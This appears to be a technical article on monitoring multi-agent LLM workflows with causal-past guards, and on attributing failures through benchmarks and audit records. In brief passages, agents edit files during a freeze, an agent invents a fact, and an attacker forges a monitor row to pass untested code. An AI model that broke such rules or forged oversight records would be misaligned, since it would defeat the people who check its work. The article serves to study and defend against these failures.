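Each row shows the counters of the agent that acted. At step 8 the committer's counter for the test runner is 2, so only the test runner's first two events are in the causal past of the decision. The failure was the test runner's third event, so it is not in that causal past, even though it happened before the decision in real time.

### The operators

CPL has the usual operators for one agent's own history and adds a way to refer to another agent's.

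| Notation | Meaning at the current event |
|---|---|
| $\mathsf{Y}\varphi$, "previous" | $\varphi$ held at this agent's previous event |
| $\varphi_1\,\mathsf{S}\,\varphi_2$, "since" | $\varphi_2$ held at this or an earlier event of this agent, and $\varphi_1$ has held at every event after that one |
| $@A(\varphi)$ | $\varphi$ held at the latest visible event of agent $A$ |
| $@A.x$ | the value of variable $x$ at that event |

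Let $M$ be the run, $e$ the current event, $E_A$ the events of agent $A$ and $\le_M$ the causal order. The latest visible event of $A$ is then

$$\mathrm{last}_A(e) = \max\{f \in E_A \mid f \le_M e\}$$

and $@A(\varphi)$ holds at $e$ if this event exists and $\varphi$ holds there. There is never more than one candidate for the maximum, because each agent's events form a single line.

The test runner and the security agent each store the candidate they are working on and a status. With $T$ for the test runner and $V$ for the security agent, which looks for vulnerabilities, the committer's guard is

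$$\begin{aligned}
&@T.\text{candidate} = \text{candidate} \;\land\; @V.\text{candidate} = \text{candidate}\\
\land\;& @T(\text{status} \ne \text{failed} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{status} = \text{passed})\\
\land\;& @V(\text{status} \ne \text{critical} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{status} = \text{cleared})
\end{aligned}$$

A plain "candidate" is the committer's own value.

The test runner resets its status when it starts on a new candidate, and the guard is sensitive to how it does so. Suppose it has passed candidate 1, then takes up candidate 2 and sets its status to "pending". "Pending" is not "failed", so "not failed since passed" is still true because of candidate 1. The candidate now matches too, and the guard would allow candidate 2 to merge before its tests have finished. The condition has to exclude "pending" as well:

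$$@T(\text{status} \notin \{\text{failed}, \text{pending}\} \;\mathsf{S}\; \text{status} = \text{passed})$$

If the status has only these three values, this is the same as requiring that it is "passed" now, so a simple comparison is enough. "Since" becomes useful when the status can take other values, such as "running extra checks", that should leave an earlier pass valid. The security condition also needs its own carefully chosen reset.

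Negation can also cause errors. If no event of the test runner is visible, every formula of the form $@T(\ldots)$ is false, so $\lnot @T(\text{status} = \text{failed})$ is true. A committer with that guard would merge even if it had received nothing from the test runner. A rule that requires a visible pass blocks the merge in this case, much as the deploy rule does after a reset.

### What the monitor does at each event

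Each agent's monitor stores a vector clock and a table with one row per agent. A row holds the truth value of every subformula at that agent's latest visible event, along with any variables that guards read from other agents. The counter for an agent shows which of its events the row describes. At every event, the monitor does the following:

1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the message's counters with its own. Wherever the message's counter is higher, it copies that agent's row and counter from the message.
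2. It adds 1 to its own counter and updates its own variables.
3. It evaluates every subformula, starting with the smallest. "Since" needs only the value from this agent's previous event, as in the one-bit monitor for the deploy rule. For $@B(\varphi)$, the monitor looks up $\varphi$ in the row for $B$.
4. It saves the results in its own row. If the event sends a message, it attaches the clock and the table.

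In the run above, the test runner's monitor evaluates the test condition as true at step 1. The message sent at step 2 carries this result with the counter 2. The committer's counter for the test runner is still 0, so its monitor copies the row at step 3. The proposal at step 5 has a counter of 0 for the test runner, so it doesn't change that row. At step 8 the committer's monitor looks up the test condition, finds it true and compares the candidates. If the security part is also true, the committer merges. It doesn't need the test runner's history, because the test runner's monitor has already evaluated the condition over it.

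In ZipperGen the comparison of candidates looks like this:

```
same_candidate = At[TestRunner].candidate == Here.candidate

if same_candidate @ Committer:
    ...
```

The method dates from at least 2004, when Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, in *Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems*, defined PT-DTL, a past-time logic whose formulas each belong to one process and can refer to the state of others. In their survey *Runtime Verification for Decentralised and Distributed Systems*, Francalanza, Pérez and Sánchez describe its operator $@_j\varphi$, which gives the most recent value of $\varphi$ according to process $j$, and note that PT-DTL monitors communicate only by adding information to messages that the program sends anyway. Bauer and Falcone's monitors, by contrast, send their own messages and need a shared clock. CPL adopts PT-DTL's style of operator. Its main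 addition is to use the formulas as guards inside the workflow, whereas Sen and colleagues used them to detect violations.

### A message that arrives out of order

ZipperGen's queues keep messages from one agent to another in order, but information can reach the committer by two routes. For example, the test runner might report the pass to the orchestrator, which then sends the proposal to the committer, but report the failure to the committer directly.

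| Step | Event | Counters (test runner, orchestrator, committer) | Committer's row for the test runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | required tests pass | 1, 0, 0 | empty |
| 2 | test runner sends "passed" to orchestrator | 2, 0, 0 | empty |
| 3 | orchestrator receives it | 2, 1, 0 | empty |
| 4 | orchestrator sends proposal | 2, 2, 0 | empty |
| 5 | further check fails | 3, 0, 0 | empty |
| 6 | test runner sends "failed" to committer | 4, 0, 0 | empty |
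| 7 | committer receives "failed" | 4, 0, 1 | event 4: failed |
| 8 | committer receives proposal | 4, 2, 2 | event 4: failed |
| 9 | committer decides | 4, 2, 3 | event 4: failed, so block |

The proposal arrives last, and its row for the test runner records that the tests have passed. A committer that relied on the most recent message would merge. The monitor compares the proposal's counter for the test runner, 2, with its own, 4, and keeps its own row because it is newer. It copies the orchestrator's row from the proposal because that row is new.

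Vector clocks are also used to delay messages that arrive out of order. In an example from *Verified Causal Broadcast with Liquid Haskell* (2022), Alice has lost something and then writes "Found it!", and Bob replies "Glad to hear it!". If Carol's computer receives Bob's reply first, it buffers the reply until Alice's message arrives. The clocks in that method count delivered messages, not all events. Buffering wouldn't help the committer here, because the proposal and the failure report are concurrent and neither has to wait for the other. A buffered message may also contain evidence of a violation, and Francalanza and colleagues point out that enforcing delivery order stops monitors from detecting some violations early.

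### What the theorem guarantees

The correctness theorem says that once the monitor of agent $A$ has processed an event $e$, its computed value for every formula $\varphi$ agrees with the definition:

$$\mathrm{val}_A^e(\varphi) = 1 \iff M, e \models \varphi$$

This holds for every run and every processing order that respects causality, so concurrent events can be processed in either order. The proof goes through the events one by one, and the only difficult case is the receipt of a message. The test runner's events visible to an agent always form an unbroken series starting with the first, so combining the sender's series with the receiver's gives the longer of the two. Taking the higher counter and its row therefore neither loses nor adds information.

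Lean has checked the definitions, the update on receipt and the theorem, with no gaps in the proof and no additional axioms. The proof covers the algorithm but not ZipperGen's Python code, which could still contain bugs. The control messages ensure that all agents follow the committer's choice; the theorem alone does not show this.

More importantly, the theorem establishes that the monitor's result is correct about the causal past, not necessarily about the state of the whole system. If the test runner sets its status to "passed" after running the wrong tests, the guard reports a pass, which is correct under the theorem. Unlike Kekatos and colleagues' monitor for a whole system, a CPL guard never has to return "unknown", because it depends only on what is visible to the committer, and the committer's monitor always has that information.

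### A failure still in transit

In the first run, the guard allows the merge at step 8 while the failure report is still in transit. A central monitor that sorts events by sending time would block the merge.

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* defends the guard's verdict on the grounds that the committer can't act on a message it hasn't received, and that the policy is to merge once the required tests have passed unless a later failure is visible. This fairly describes what the committer can enforce alone, but the merge may still be a bad one. If a central monitor has the complete log in time, its verdict is more useful than the guard's.

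Whether the local verdict is good enough depends on how much harm a mistake could do before it is corrected. A merge into a development branch is easy to revert. The failure report will arrive soon afterwards with a counter of 4, the committer's row will change to "failed", and a second guard can start the reversal. The team loses a few minutes and can keep its agents working in parallel. With a production release, a payment or a deletion, however, the correction may arrive too late to prevent the damage.

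For such actions the committer can ask for a fresh result. It sends the test runner a request and waits for the reply. In the example, the test runner receives the request after it has found the failure, so its reply carries the failed status. The guard can insist on this exchange, because CPL's operators can be nested:

$$@T(@C.\text{candidate} = \text{candidate})$$

Here $C$ is the committer. The formula compares the test runner's candidate at its latest visible event with the committer's candidate as visible from that event. The full guard is true only if the test runner had already learned that the committer was considering this candidate when it produced the test result, so a result from before the request doesn't satisfy it.

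Even a fresh reply can become outdated, because the test runner might find a failure one second after sending it. Another request would have the same problem. To avoid it, the test runner has to reach a point after which its answer can't change, for example by finishing all checks on a fixed commit and then sending a final report. The workflow can place the merge after that report, and Bollig and colleagues show that the local programs will keep this order. The committer then has to wait for the slowest check.

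Some facts, such as a manager's approval, never become final. The manager can withdraw the approval at any time, so any report from the manager's side can become outdated. The withdrawal and the use of the approval therefore have to go through one common record, such as CapLease's ledger.

CPL also does not track elapsed time. The guard treats the latest visible test result the same whether it is two seconds or two days old. A team that cares about age has to store a timestamp as a variable and compare it in the guard, which again raises the question of whose clock to trust.

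### What the messages cost

With $n$ agents, $s$ subformulas and $v$ variables that guards read from other agents, each message carries $n$ counters, up to $n \times s$ truth values and up to $n \times v$ variable values. The guard for the code review has 13 subformulas if each comparison counts as one, and it reads one variable, the candidate, from other agents. Each message among the four agents therefore carries four counters, up to 52 truth values and up to four candidate identifiers.

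Adding reviewers lengthens both the guard and the table, so the number of truth values grows roughly with the square of the number of reviewers. The sizes below are calculated, not measured. They assume that each new reviewer adds two conditions like those above, with its own status words, and that each truth value takes one bit, each counter 4 bytes and each candidate identifier 20 bytes.

| Reviewers | Agents | Subformulas | Truth values per message | Added to each message |
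|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 13 | 52 | about 100 bytes |
| 10 | 12 | 69 | 828 | about 400 bytes |
| 50 | 52 | 349 | 18,148 | about 3.5 kilobytes |

A text format such as JSON would take several times as much space, but that is still small compared with the prompts that agents exchange. Processing time grows in the same way, because the monitor may have to copy every row when it receives a message. A few thousand simple operations take very little time compared with a model call.

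The variables deserve more attention than the formulas because they can make messages much larger. If a guard compared whole 10-kilobyte test reports instead of candidate identifiers, every message among four agents could carry 40 kilobytes of reports, even between agents that have nothing to do with testing. It is better to store a hash of each report, which also keeps the contents private from the agents the table passes through.

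The counters have no upper limit, so the monitor state can grow, unlike the constant-size state for a single agent. Earlier theoretical work shows that a monitor with a fixed number of states can't in general track the latest values exactly. In practice, the length of the run limits the counters, and a 4-byte counter can count four billion events.

### When a model writes the workflow

ZipperGen can also have a language model write part of a workflow during a run. It checks the result for errors of syntax, type and data flow before running it. Bollig and colleagues tested this with an arithmetic task for three calculator agents. The models had to write a workflow that computed

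$$(2-4)\times(2+3) + \frac{3}{3-x}$$

for $x = 2$ or $x = 3$, and that returned 0 for the whole expression if the division was by zero. Each model had ten runs with up to eight attempts per run.

| Model | Runs with an accepted workflow | Accepted on first attempt | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |
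| Qwen2.5 7B and 14B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models are old, and current ones would probably do much better. The more lasting result is that a workflow can be accepted and still be wrong. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid workflow every time, but four of the ten gave the wrong answer. Every incorrect workflow in the test set only the fraction to 0, which gives −10 for $x = 3$.

The same gap exists for guards. The guard "Not failed since passed" has no syntax or type errors, and the theorem guarantees that the monitor evaluates it exactly, yet it can let an untested candidate through. A team that has a model write its guards should therefore test them on short runs with known answers, including one where the test runner has just moved on to a new candidate.

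### A fixed set of agents

The vector clock has one counter per agent, and the theory assumes the set of agents is fixed from the start. If a harness starts a new subagent halfway through a run, the clock has no counter for it. When a model writes a workflow during a run, ZipperGen avoids this problem by giving the new workers a separate scope with their own queues. The workers can't read the outer workflow's variables, and the outer workflow receives only a declared return value from them. A guard in the outer workflow therefore can't refer to a worker's latest test status unless the returned value includes it.

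Restarts can also disrupt the counters. If the test runner crashed after its fourth event and restarted with its counter at 0, its next reports would be numbered 1, 2 and 3. The committer's monitor would discard them as outdated and keep the old row, which might contain "passed". The test runner therefore has to recover its counter before it sends anything. ZipperGen can store messages, decisions and results in a SQLite database and replay this history after a restart to continue where it stopped. In one of its examples, a workflow that was waiting for a person's approval resumes without asking again. The replay should also restore the counters, provided the database recorded each message before the agent sent it.

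Losing a message is less dangerous than losing a counter. In the theory, a lost message is one that stays in transit forever. The guard's answer is still correct for the causal past, but the committer may keep using an old result until a later message brings a newer row.

The method also relies on every agent's program to pass on the table accurately. ZipperGen's runtime fills in the counters and truth values, so a model that misunderstands its task can't change them by writing a wrong sentence, but an attacker who controls one agent's machine could. For example, the attacker could forge a row for the test runner with the status "passed" and a counter of 1,000,000. The committer's monitor would copy the row because its counter is higher, and would then reject the test runner's genuine reports for the rest of the run. Each agent could sign its own row so that others can pass it on but not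 alter it, though a compromised test runner could still sign a false pass.

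## Finding the agent responsible: Who&When and the state-transfer experiment

When an agent merges untested code, the monitor's log shows which action broke the rule and, if the harness labels its events, which agent performed it. To prevent another such merge, the team also has to find the step that caused it, which a different agent may have taken. A log alone can't establish which person or organisation is responsible for the damage.

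A harmful action often results from an earlier mistake. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study of agent-written security patches. Some patches passed their functional checks but were still vulnerable, and the problem rarely originated in the edit itself.

### A merge with two causes

Suppose the committer may merge a candidate only if the tests have passed on that candidate.

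| Step | Agent | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | test runner | reports that the tests pass on candidate 1 |
| 2 | coding agent | makes a small fix, which creates candidate 2 |
| 3 | orchestrator | proposes candidate 2 to the committer with the note "tests passed" |
| 4 | committer | merges candidate 2 without checking which candidate passed |

The committer performed the forbidden action. To find the cause, the team can check, for each step, whether correcting it would have prevented the violation. If the orchestrator had requested a new test run at step 3, the committer would have received candidate 2 only after it passed. If the committer had compared the candidates at step 4, it would have refused to merge. Either correction would have been enough, so this counterfactual test identifies both steps as causes.

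There would also have been no violation without the edit at step 2, but the coding agent was allowed to edit. Correcting a step only makes sense if the step failed to meet some standard. In *A General Trace-Based Framework of Logical Causality*, Gössler and Le Métayer (2013) therefore give each component its own specification, separate from the rule for the whole system. Only a component that broke its own specification can be a cause. They then work out how the run could have continued if that component had behaved correctly. Its fault is a necessary cause if the system's rule would then have held. The fault is a sufficient cause if the system would still have broken the rule had every other component behaved correctly.

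In the example, the failure required both the orchestrator's fault and the committer's fault. In other cases, either of two faults can be enough on its own. Suppose the team freezes the code after the tests pass and tells the committer to merge whatever is in the working directory. Coding agents A and B each edit a file despite the freeze. Either edit alone would have made the test result outdated.

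| Fault | Would correcting it alone have prevented the violation? | Would it have caused the violation alone? |
|---|---|---|
| orchestrator's proposal | yes | no |
| committer's missing check | yes | no |
| A's edit during the freeze | no | yes |
| B's edit during the freeze | no | yes |

A search for a single faulty step finds two in the stale merge. It finds none in the broken freeze, because correcting only one of the two edits would not have helped.

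Sometimes no agent is at fault. In the code-review workflow, every agent followed its instructions, but the committer merged while a failure report was still in transit. This happened because the policy didn't require a fresh result, so any responsibility lies with whoever wrote the policy.

Language models also make it hard to know what would have happened after a correction. If the team reruns the system from the corrected step, the outcome may differ by chance. The team should therefore also rerun the original step several times and compare how often the violation recurs with and without the correction.

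### Who&When

Much of the research on attribution uses Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failed multi-agent runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes its two parts. The 58 "hand-crafted" logs come from Magentic-One, a system with fixed agent roles. The 126 "algorithm-generated" logs come from CaptainAgent, which assembles a team of agents for each task. The tasks come from two benchmarks for general-purpose assistants. For each log, experts agreed on the responsible agent, the decisive step and the reason for the failure.

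The decisive step is the earliest one whose correction would have saved the run:

$$i^* = \min\{i \mid \text{the run succeeds if step } i \text{ is corrected}\}$$

When there are several candidates, taking the minimum always gives a single answer. In the stale merge, that answer is the orchestrator's proposal at step 3, provided the edit at step 2 counts as correct.

The first attempts to automate this did poorly. Researchers gave a language model the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly asked which half contained the error. The best of these three methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Liao and colleagues compare later methods, none of which receives the correct answer to the task:

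| Method | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step | Generated: agent | Generated: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random guess | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| whole log in one prompt | 48.3% | 5.2% | 59.5% | 15.9% |
| CHIEF | 72.4% | 29.3% | 68.8% | 45.6% |
| EMFA | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |

EMFA is Liao and colleagues' own method. It starts at the step where the failure becomes visible and uses a language model to reconstruct which steps used information from which earlier ones. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat an action without progress. From these it selects at most four candidate steps and uses the model to estimate, from the log and without rerunning the system, whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure. CHIEF also builds a graph of causes from the log.

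*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the log through an open-weight model, records the model's internal activations at each step, and trains a small network to identify the step where the failure began. It reached 33.3% on the hand-crafted logs. Its lead over EMFA on those logs is equivalent to about a third of one log, so the two perform about equally well.

Part of the early difficulty was that the models were weaker. GPT-4o, given the whole log in a single prompt, found the right step in 5% of the hand-crafted cases, while Jin and colleagues got 18% from the same approach with GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither team tested the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

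### Naming the agent is easier

A method has far fewer agents than steps to choose from. *POIROT* (2026), another attribution method, uses 121 of the generated logs, which have two to four agents each. The hand-crafted logs have up to 130 steps. A method can also get the agent right by accident. If it picks the orchestrator's fifth message when the error was in the second, its choice of agent still counts as correct.

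Even people find the responsible step harder to identify than the responsible agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled failed runs independently before discussing them. Their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

For repairs, however, knowing which step went wrong is usually more useful than knowing which agent did. Naming the orchestrator doesn't narrow the search much if it acted forty times in the run. A shortlist of likely steps can help, because a person can check five steps much faster than a hundred. On one set of logs, ReCast's top-ranked step was correct in 36% of cases, and the correct step was among its top five in 78%.

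*POIROT* was also tested on systems where more than one component could be at fault. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the set of faulty components. This format would suit the broken freeze, which no Who&When label fits.

### Fuller traces and injected errors

Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of its cases, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause of the failure from these outputs. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failed runs with the full inputs, tool logs and agent configurations, plus an environment for repeating the runs.

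Given full traces and the correct answer to the task, an attribution agent that could search the records named the right agent in 66% of cases and the right step in 30%. Without the inputs and configurations, these figures fell to 54% and 17%. Step accuracy fell more, probably because an agent's role is often clear from its messages, whereas judging a step requires knowing what information the agent had. For example, a committer's decision looks different if it received only "tests passed" than if it saw the candidate number.

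Letting the attribution agent rerun the system from suspected steps raised its score for identifying the faulty step from 30% to 33%, a small gain for the extra work. The reruns barely changed its score for identifying the agent responsible.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently from Who&When. If a later agent is supposed to catch an error and misses it, the later agent is responsible, because the run could still have been saved until then. In Chen and colleagues' example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier misses it two steps later. The verifier is responsible under TraceElephant's definition, and the agent that invented the fact is responsible under Who&When's earliest-step rule. In the stale merge, TraceElephant's definition would make the committer responsible if it was supposed to check the candidate. Scores on the two benchmarks therefore measure agreement with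 different conventions. A team has to choose one before it compares agents, or record both faults.

Larger benchmarks avoid this ambiguity by inserting the error deliberately. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs. Its pipeline replays the beginning of a successful run exactly and then injects a failure, so the correct label is known. ReCast found the right step in 91% of its test cases after training on other runs from the same benchmark.

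That score is weak evidence of performance on natural failures. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step without special training, found 64% of the planted errors but only 19% of the errors in the hand-crafted logs. Part of the gap comes from the difference in the number of steps, since random guessing also does better on the planted errors, at 26% compared with 6%. But a planted error may also stand out from the text around it. The benchmark's files can also contain metadata that reveals where the error was planted, which *BLADE* (2026), a method tested on both kinds of failure, removes first.

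### Failed tasks and broken rules

All these benchmarks start from runs in which the agents failed their task, usually by giving a wrong answer, so they would not include an agent that completes its task by breaking a rule. For example, the stale merge counts as a success if candidate 2 happens to work.

A monitor should make attribution easier in one respect, because it identifies the exact action that broke the rule, while a wrong answer at the end of a run may have no obvious starting point. The counterfactual question is then whether that action would still have occurred, which is narrower than whether the whole task would have succeeded. The benchmarks don't measure how much this helps.

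AgentRx comes closest to attributing rule violations. According to Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents*, it derives executable checks from tool descriptions and domain policies, then logs the evidence for each violation step by step. It uses this log to identify the first step from which the agent could no longer recover, and it found that step 23.6% more often than methods that only prompt a model. Its benchmark has 115 failed runs, some from tau-bench's customer-service tasks, but the step that caused a run to fail may not be the one that first violated a policy.

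### Following one delegation

Most of these methods infer from text how information moved between agents. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that the harness record it directly. A state transfer is any point at which the harness moves information, for example from a tool result into the model's context, from the context into a summary, or from an agent to its subagent. At each transfer, the harness writes a record that includes the following:

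| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| acting component | the harness, model, subagent or user that acted |
| responsible principal | the party on whose behalf it acted |
| input and output lineage | identifiers, hashes and trust labels of the content that went in and came out |
| approval state | the permission or approval in force, and how often the agent has used that approval |
| hash link | a hash of the previous record |

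The record also has a timestamp and the results of any checks. The timestamp and the approval state were both missing from the recorded attack logs.

The stale merge would leave these records, starting with the orchestrator's delegation to the test runner:

| Record | Transfer | Acting component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | delegation | orchestrator | candidate 1 | a test task |
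| 2 | action | test runner | the test task | "pass" for candidate 1 |
| 3 | returned result | test runner | the output of record 2 | the message "tests passed" |
| 4 | delegation | orchestrator | the message from record 3, candidate 2 | a merge task |
| 5 | action | committer | the merge task | candidate 2 merged |

At record 1, the harness also logs the permissions the test runner receives and checks that the orchestrator has them itself. In all five records, the responsible principal is the user who asked for the change.

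An investigator starts at record 5 and follows the inputs backwards. The merge task came from record 4, which combined candidate 2 with a message about tests. That message traces back through records 3 and 2 to candidate 1. The mismatch therefore entered at record 4, in the orchestrator's step. A log of tool calls would contain only records 2 and 5, so the investigator might see that the candidates differ, but not where the agents mixed them up.

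An investigator can't tell from the records whether the orchestrator or the committer was responsible, because that depends on whether the committer had a duty to check. More generally, lineage shows which content was in a model's context, but not which parts of it affected the model's decision. If a merge decision had a hundred inputs, the investigator still needs a counterfactual test to find the one that mattered.

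The hash links make later changes detectable. With $r_n$ for the contents of record $n$ and $H$ for a hash function, each link is

$$h_n = H(r_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

If someone changes record 2, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 3. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, points out that this kind of hash chain can't reveal the removal of its latest records, since no later record stores their hashes. The operator can make such removals detectable by regularly publishing the latest hash somewhere else.

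### The 240-run experiment

To test these records, the researchers built a small harness and ran 240 multi-step sequences through it, 120 harmless and 120 with a planted fault. There were 20 runs for each of six kinds of fault:

- a tool result with planted instructions and a forged source
- a compaction that dropped a rule
- a memory entry that lost the limits on its source's authority
- an approval reused after a rollback
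- a rollback that left old state on the model's server
- a subagent that exceeded its permissions or passed on untrusted content

The experiment compared the state-transfer records with two simpler logs. One contained only tool calls. The other followed OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software, which records each operation as a "span" with details such as its time and type.

| Log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Correct step found |
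|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| state-transfer records, without model-based checks | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| state-transfer records, with all checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The spans contained no lasting record of approvals, so legitimate privileged actions looked suspicious. The tool log raised no false alarms but missed faults that passed through memory, rollbacks or summaries. The model-based checks helped only when a summary dropped a rule but kept the names and identifiers that a simple text comparison checks.

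The researchers then removed one group of fields at a time:

| Fields removed | Correct step found | Faulty runs lost, out of 118 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 98.3% | 0 |
| lineage | 48.3% | 60 |
| approval and server state | 65.0% | 40 |
| changes made by compaction | 83.3% | 18 |

The losses add up to 118, the number of faults that the complete records traced correctly. We would expect this if each fault left its evidence in only one group of fields. The losses of 60 and 40 also match the number of faults in three and two complete fault types. Real failures are unlikely to divide so neatly, because a dropped rule, an outdated memory and a reused approval may all contribute to one bad action.

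The researchers designed the faults, the records and the checks, so the 98.3% result means that the records contain the evidence they were designed to capture. We can't infer from it how often the records would reveal the cause of an unplanned failure, and it isn't comparable with the 33% on Who&When. The researchers couldn't test the method on Who&When because its logs don't contain the internal transfers. The comparison with simpler logs is more informative, because no analysis can recover a link that the harness never recorded.

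Delegation records are small and quick to write, with a median write time of 15 microseconds and an average size of 530 bytes. These figures don't include the checks that call a model.

### Proof of authority

An agent's log entry may say that it acted for a particular user, but another company's tool has no reason to trust that log. Signed delegation chains address this. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, presents a protocol in which each agent passes on its authority in a signed token that the next agent can extend but not alter. For the merge, it would work like this:

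1. The user's system signs a first block that allows testing and merging, sets a spending limit and an expiry time, and permits up to three delegations.
2. The orchestrator adds a block that names the committer, allows only merging and states the purpose. It signs this block with its own key.
3. The committer sends the chain with its merge request. The repository's server checks every signature, the expiry time and the number of delegations, and confirms that each block grants no more than the one before.
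4. The committer may add a final block with a hash of the result and the cost.

In Prakash's tests, this protocol rejected all 600 attacks of six types. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the types but not the other two, which were delegating too many times and delegating without a stated purpose. The protocol added 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took 2.7 seconds.

In the stale merge, every signature would be valid. The committer had permission to merge, and the chain proves who gave it that permission but doesn't record which candidate the tests had covered. Prakash states that the protocol doesn't address the misuse of permissions that an agent legitimately holds. The stated purpose doesn't help much either, because the server only checks that the field isn't empty. By default, the final block is the agent's own account of its work, and the signature proves who wrote that account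 but not whether it is true.

Muruaga's system has a gateway calculate the narrowing of permissions at each delegation, so an agent can't simply grant too much. If $S(p_i)$ is what the agent at position $i$ may do, then

$$S(p_i) = S(p_{i-1}) \sqcap S_{\text{role}}(p_i)$$

The operator $\sqcap$ keeps only the resources, actions and types of data that both scopes allow, and prohibits any combination of actions that either scope prohibits. The gateway also stores evidence before each action and blocks the action if the evidence can't be stored. It made the expected decision in all 99 test scenarios, which had chains of two to eight delegations. But Muruaga, too, leaves open whether an action within an agent's permissions was the right one.

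A signed chain can still help find a cause when the mistake was granting a permission. If a subagent deletes a database it should never have had access to, the chain shows which agent passed on that permission.

Technical attribution can also connect an agent to the person or organisation behind it, but *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* separates this from legal or organisational responsibility. The paper describes a national identity system that links each agent to a verified legal entity. Two public agencies hold separate parts of the link, and an investigator needs a legal order for each to find out who is behind the agent. Even then, a court or a contract has to determine whether the user, the company that runs the agent or its developer must pay.

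### Does a subagent's violation count against its parent?

Two agents can also break a rule together while each stays within its permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal, then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent then holds alongside the restricted data.

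Kaptein and colleagues argue that at least two facts must pass from a subagent back to its parent's monitor state: the highest sensitivity of the data it accessed, and any information barriers that now apply. The parent's state needs this update even if the parent did nothing wrong. For example, if a subagent reads customer records and returns a summary, the parent's "has read customer records" bit must change to 1. Otherwise, the monitor could let the parent post the summary on a public website.

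They leave open whether the subagent's violation should also count against the parent. In their framework, each task ends with a score between 0 and 1 for the probability of a violation, and an organisation limits the sum of these scores across all its agents. Suppose a parent's own actions score 0.1 and its subagent's score 0.3. If the two risks are independent, the probability of at least one violation is

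$$1 - (1 - 0.1)(1 - 0.3) = 0.37$$

If an organisation assigns 0.37 to the parent and adds the subagent's 0.3, the total of 0.67 counts the subagent's risk twice. If it keeps the scores separate, the total is 0.4, but a parent that delegates every risky action will look almost perfectly safe. Scoring the parent and subagent as one task, at 0.37, avoids both problems, but the organisation can't tell from that score which of them to fix.

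Kaptein and colleagues say that the choice depends on how an organisation wants to assign responsibility, and that it has no settled answer. Gössler and Le Métayer's approach suggests holding the parent responsible when it failed in a duty of its own, such as by granting too many permissions, leaving a restriction out of the task, or accepting a result that it should have checked. In the stale merge, the orchestrator passed on a test result for the wrong candidate, so the violation would count against both the orchestrator and the committer. If the orchestrator had passed on the correct result and a clear instruction, and the committer had ignored both, the violation would count only against the committer. To apply this standard, the organisation has to write down each parent's duties in advance.
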